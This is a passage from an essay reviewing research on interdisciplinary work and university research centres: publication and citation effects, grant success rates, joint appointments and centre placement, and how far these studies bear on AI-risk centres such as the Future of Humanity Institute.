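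Each paper received a score between 0 and 1 based on the fields of the works it cited. The formula is 1 − Σ sᵢⱼpᵢpⱼ, where pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of references in fields i and j, and sᵢⱼ is the similarity between them. Suppose half of a paper's references are to philosophy and half to computer science, and the similarity between the two fields is 0.1. The score is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.05), or 0.45. If the fields were economics and statistics, with a similarity of 0.6, the score would be 0.2. These similarities are invented, but they show that papers score higher when they combine less similar fields.

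Leahey and colleagues found that a 0.1 rise in a scientist's average interdisciplinarity score was associated with about 7.7% fewer papers over a career and about 6.9% more citations. A scientist at the 80th percentile of interdisciplinarity wrote 24 papers and received 297 citations, compared with 26 papers and 253 citations for one at the 20th percentile. After accounting for the citations lost by writing fewer papers, the researchers found a slightly negative total effect on citations.

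A difference of two papers over a career is small, and a hiring panel would probably not notice it. Citations also varied more for interdisciplinary work. Among 647 scientists who had written both kinds of paper, their standard deviation was 30.4 for the more interdisciplinary papers and 24.2 for the others. A centre that does this kind of work should expect more papers with either very many or very few citations.

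Selection is less of a problem here than in the comparisons of members and non-members. Leahey and colleagues followed the same people over time and found that they published less in the years when their work was more interdisciplinary. The pattern therefore can't be explained by slow writers being drawn to interdisciplinary work. Something that changes from year to year, such as starting in an unfamiliar field, could still produce it.

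They also tested whether centres help, using papers from the five years before and the five years after a centre's founding. They found no sign that membership made interdisciplinary work quicker or brought it more citations. The scientists' papers became slightly more interdisciplinary after the centre opened, but science in general was moving the same way. One analysis that finds no effect is weak evidence, and these were centres for industrial research. Still, this is the most direct test of what a centre adds to interdisciplinary work.

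### Where the time goes

In a study of 711 articles from two journals, Leahey and colleagues found no relationship between an article's interdisciplinarity score and its time under review. They also collected unpublished working papers by some of the same scientists, and those that eventually appeared in a journal were, if anything, more interdisciplinary than those that had not. Academics who work across fields nonetheless often blame reviewers. In *Outcomes and Impacts of Interdisciplinary Research*, Leahey reports that 18 scholars who had trained in a second field after establishing themselves in their first complained about evaluation as well as the difficulty of the work.

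The delay seems to come earlier. In *Interdisciplinary research may lead to increased visibility but also depresses scholarly productivity*, her summary of the published article, Leahey (2017) repeats its conclusion that planning, coordinating and doing the research is the hardest part. The direct evidence for this is thin. In a survey covering 68 recent papers, scientists reported somewhat worse communication on the interdisciplinary ones, but the differences were either borderline or not statistically significant. A better clue is that teams who had already published together lost less time.

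If a philosopher and a computer scientist need a year to understand each other, a two-year contract like those at the Future of Humanity Institute leaves them one year to use what they have learned before one of them probably leaves. The Global Priorities Institute's four-year posts were better suited to this kind of work. None of these studies measured the effect of contract length, so this is an inference from the finding about repeat teams.

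The penalty was also small or absent in fields where most people already work across disciplines, such as the life sciences. Scientists who published in several fields but kept each paper within one field published more than their colleagues. An institute whose economists and philosophers each write for their own field may therefore avoid most of the penalty. It may also miss the benefit, if it brought them together to produce papers that neither could have written alone.

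### Grant panels

Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, analysed all 18,476 applications to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme from 2010 to 2014. Their data had the advantage of including rejected applications, which published lists of awards leave out. The programme covers all subjects, so philosophers and engineers compete under the same rules.

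Applicants had to choose from 1,238 research codes and give the percentage of their project that belonged to each. The codes form a tree, with related subjects on neighbouring branches. Bromham and colleagues scored each project's mix of codes with a measure biologists use for how varied a group of species is. Scores run from 0, for a project with a single code, to a maximum of 1. A project by biologists and artists scores higher than one by biochemists and geneticists.

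Their fitted line has a slope of −0.40 on the logit scale, which means little until it is converted into success rates:

| Interdisciplinarity score | Predicted chance of funding |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20.5% |
| 0.5 | 17.4% |
| 1 | 14.7% |

A centre that submitted 20 applications could expect about four grants at the top of the table and about three at the bottom. The result hardly changed when Bromham and colleagues allowed for the type of university. Nearly every subject showed the same pattern, so it was not just due to applicants from successful fields teaming up with people from unsuccessful ones. Applications with more lead investigators did slightly better, which suggests that the spread of subjects, rather than the size of the team, lowers the chance of funding.

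These data don't show whether the panels were unfair. Reviewers may not understand half of the project, as researchers often suspect. Bromham and colleagues also accept that proposals combining several fields may be less focused, or weaker on average. Having different panels judge the same applications would help answer the question, but this was a study of past decisions.

The finding may help explain why the risk centres relied so heavily on private foundations, although no foundation was in the data and the centres had other reasons, including the speculative nature of their subject. Grants from a fund set up for interdisciplinary work are not necessarily easier to win. The Oxford Martin School's success rate in 2025 was one in fifteen, less than half the rate for the most interdisciplinary Australian applications.

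### Joint appointments

Universities can also connect a professor with a second discipline through a joint appointment, in which two departments share the post, or a courtesy appointment, which gives the professor a title in another department with few duties. Biancani and colleagues found that centre membership at Stanford increased activity more than either kind of appointment. Leahey and colleagues cite a further result from Stanford, that professors' productivity fell after they took a joint appointment.

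The drop is not very surprising, since a professor with two departments has two sets of meetings and two groups of colleagues to satisfy. Centre members have fewer obligations. *The Semiformal Organization*, another analysis of Stanford, places such memberships between formal departments and informal friendships, because the university sponsors them but people choose whether to join. It describes them as an effective way for a university to influence whom its staff work with and how much they produce. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which opened five years after the data of Biancani and colleagues end, has mostly used this kind of membership for its affiliated scholars.

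Those scholars already had jobs in departments, however. The Future of Humanity Institute needed to hire senior people whom its own faculty could not easily judge, and a study of voluntary membership does not cover that problem. The closest evidence comes from Leahey and colleagues, who used a 2003 national survey of American academics. Those working outside the field of their doctorate reported significantly fewer publications than those who had stayed in it. Writing for a new field may be difficult, or people who were publishing little may have been more willing to move.

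### Which office a centre reports to

None of the studies above compares centres by placement. Sabharwal and Hu mention that some centres sit inside a department and follow its administration, while others answer to an outside dean or another authority, but they compare members with non-members. *University research centers and the composition of research collaborations* examines how centres' size, mix of disciplines and outside ties affect members' collaboration. Those characteristics do not include who employs the staff.

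Mäkinen, Evans and McFarland compared three centres closely and found that people worked together differently in each. At an environmental centre, researchers from many fields pooled their knowledge to define new problems, while leaders at a centre on premature birth arranged the collaboration from above. The mission, leadership, building and division of tasks all affected how people collaborated. Three centres are too few to show how much each factor contributed, and the Oxford cases have the same limitation.

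The National Science Foundation's *Collaborative Research* award is funding a larger study, giving Northeastern University $199,845 between September 2025 and August 2027 to build a dataset of centres at more than 300 American universities. The researchers will link the centres to their members, funders and joint publications over time to identify which structural and organisational factors predict success. If they record each centre's reporting line and closing date, others could use the dataset to see whether centres under a department last longer than those under a central office.

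Researchers comparing centres would also face a selection problem, because universities do not assign centres to departments at random. A small group with one professor usually stays in that professor's department, while a centre with a large gift is more likely to get a place near the vice provost. The centre with the gift might last longer because of the money. A fair comparison would need centres of similar size and funding or, better still, centres that moved from one host to another while little else changed. The Uehiro centre's move out of Oxford's philosophy faculty is an example, but it came with a new gift.

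Closure is also an imperfect measure of failure. The Governance of AI team left Oxford in 2021 and did well elsewhere, but a dataset of universities would probably record it as a centre that closed.

### How far this applies to the risk centres

Leahey and colleagues studied scientists in physics, chemistry, biology, engineering and social science. They counted only articles in journals that a large citation database covers, which leaves out book chapters. This measure would also have excluded the book *Superintelligence*, the Future of Humanity Institute's most influential work, and a briefing for ministers from the Oxford Martin School's AI governance researchers. The Australian study is the most relevant to philosophers because it includes grant applications in philosophy, but it does not examine centres.

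The samples also leave out many of the people who lose most when a centre closes. Every centre member in Sabharwal and Hu's study had a tenured or tenure-track post. Leahey and colleagues collected information on everyone at their centres, including doctoral students, but analysed only people with a doctorate and a publication record. Their sample was also older and more productive than American scientists overall. Someone who spent two years at a centre, published nothing and left academia would appear in neither sample. The career costs may be greater for such people. *Risks and Rewards of an Interdisciplinary Research Path*, an older study of interdisciplinary programmes, found that about 16% of graduate students reported negative effects on their careers.

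These studies cover reach across disciplines more than the other two tests. They suggest that centres get people to work together, and that the work is somewhat slower and harder to fund through open competitions. They provide little evidence on whether a centre can appoint people whose work its host does not understand.

The studies measure how much grant money researchers win, not who can spend it. By that measure the Future of Humanity Institute had an excellent year in 2018, although it was never able to spend much of the grant it won. The studies do not cover the first test, whether a centre is protected in a dispute with its host. A hiring freeze would not show up in publications and citations until staff contracts had run out, and by then the centre might have closed and so be missing from the sample.
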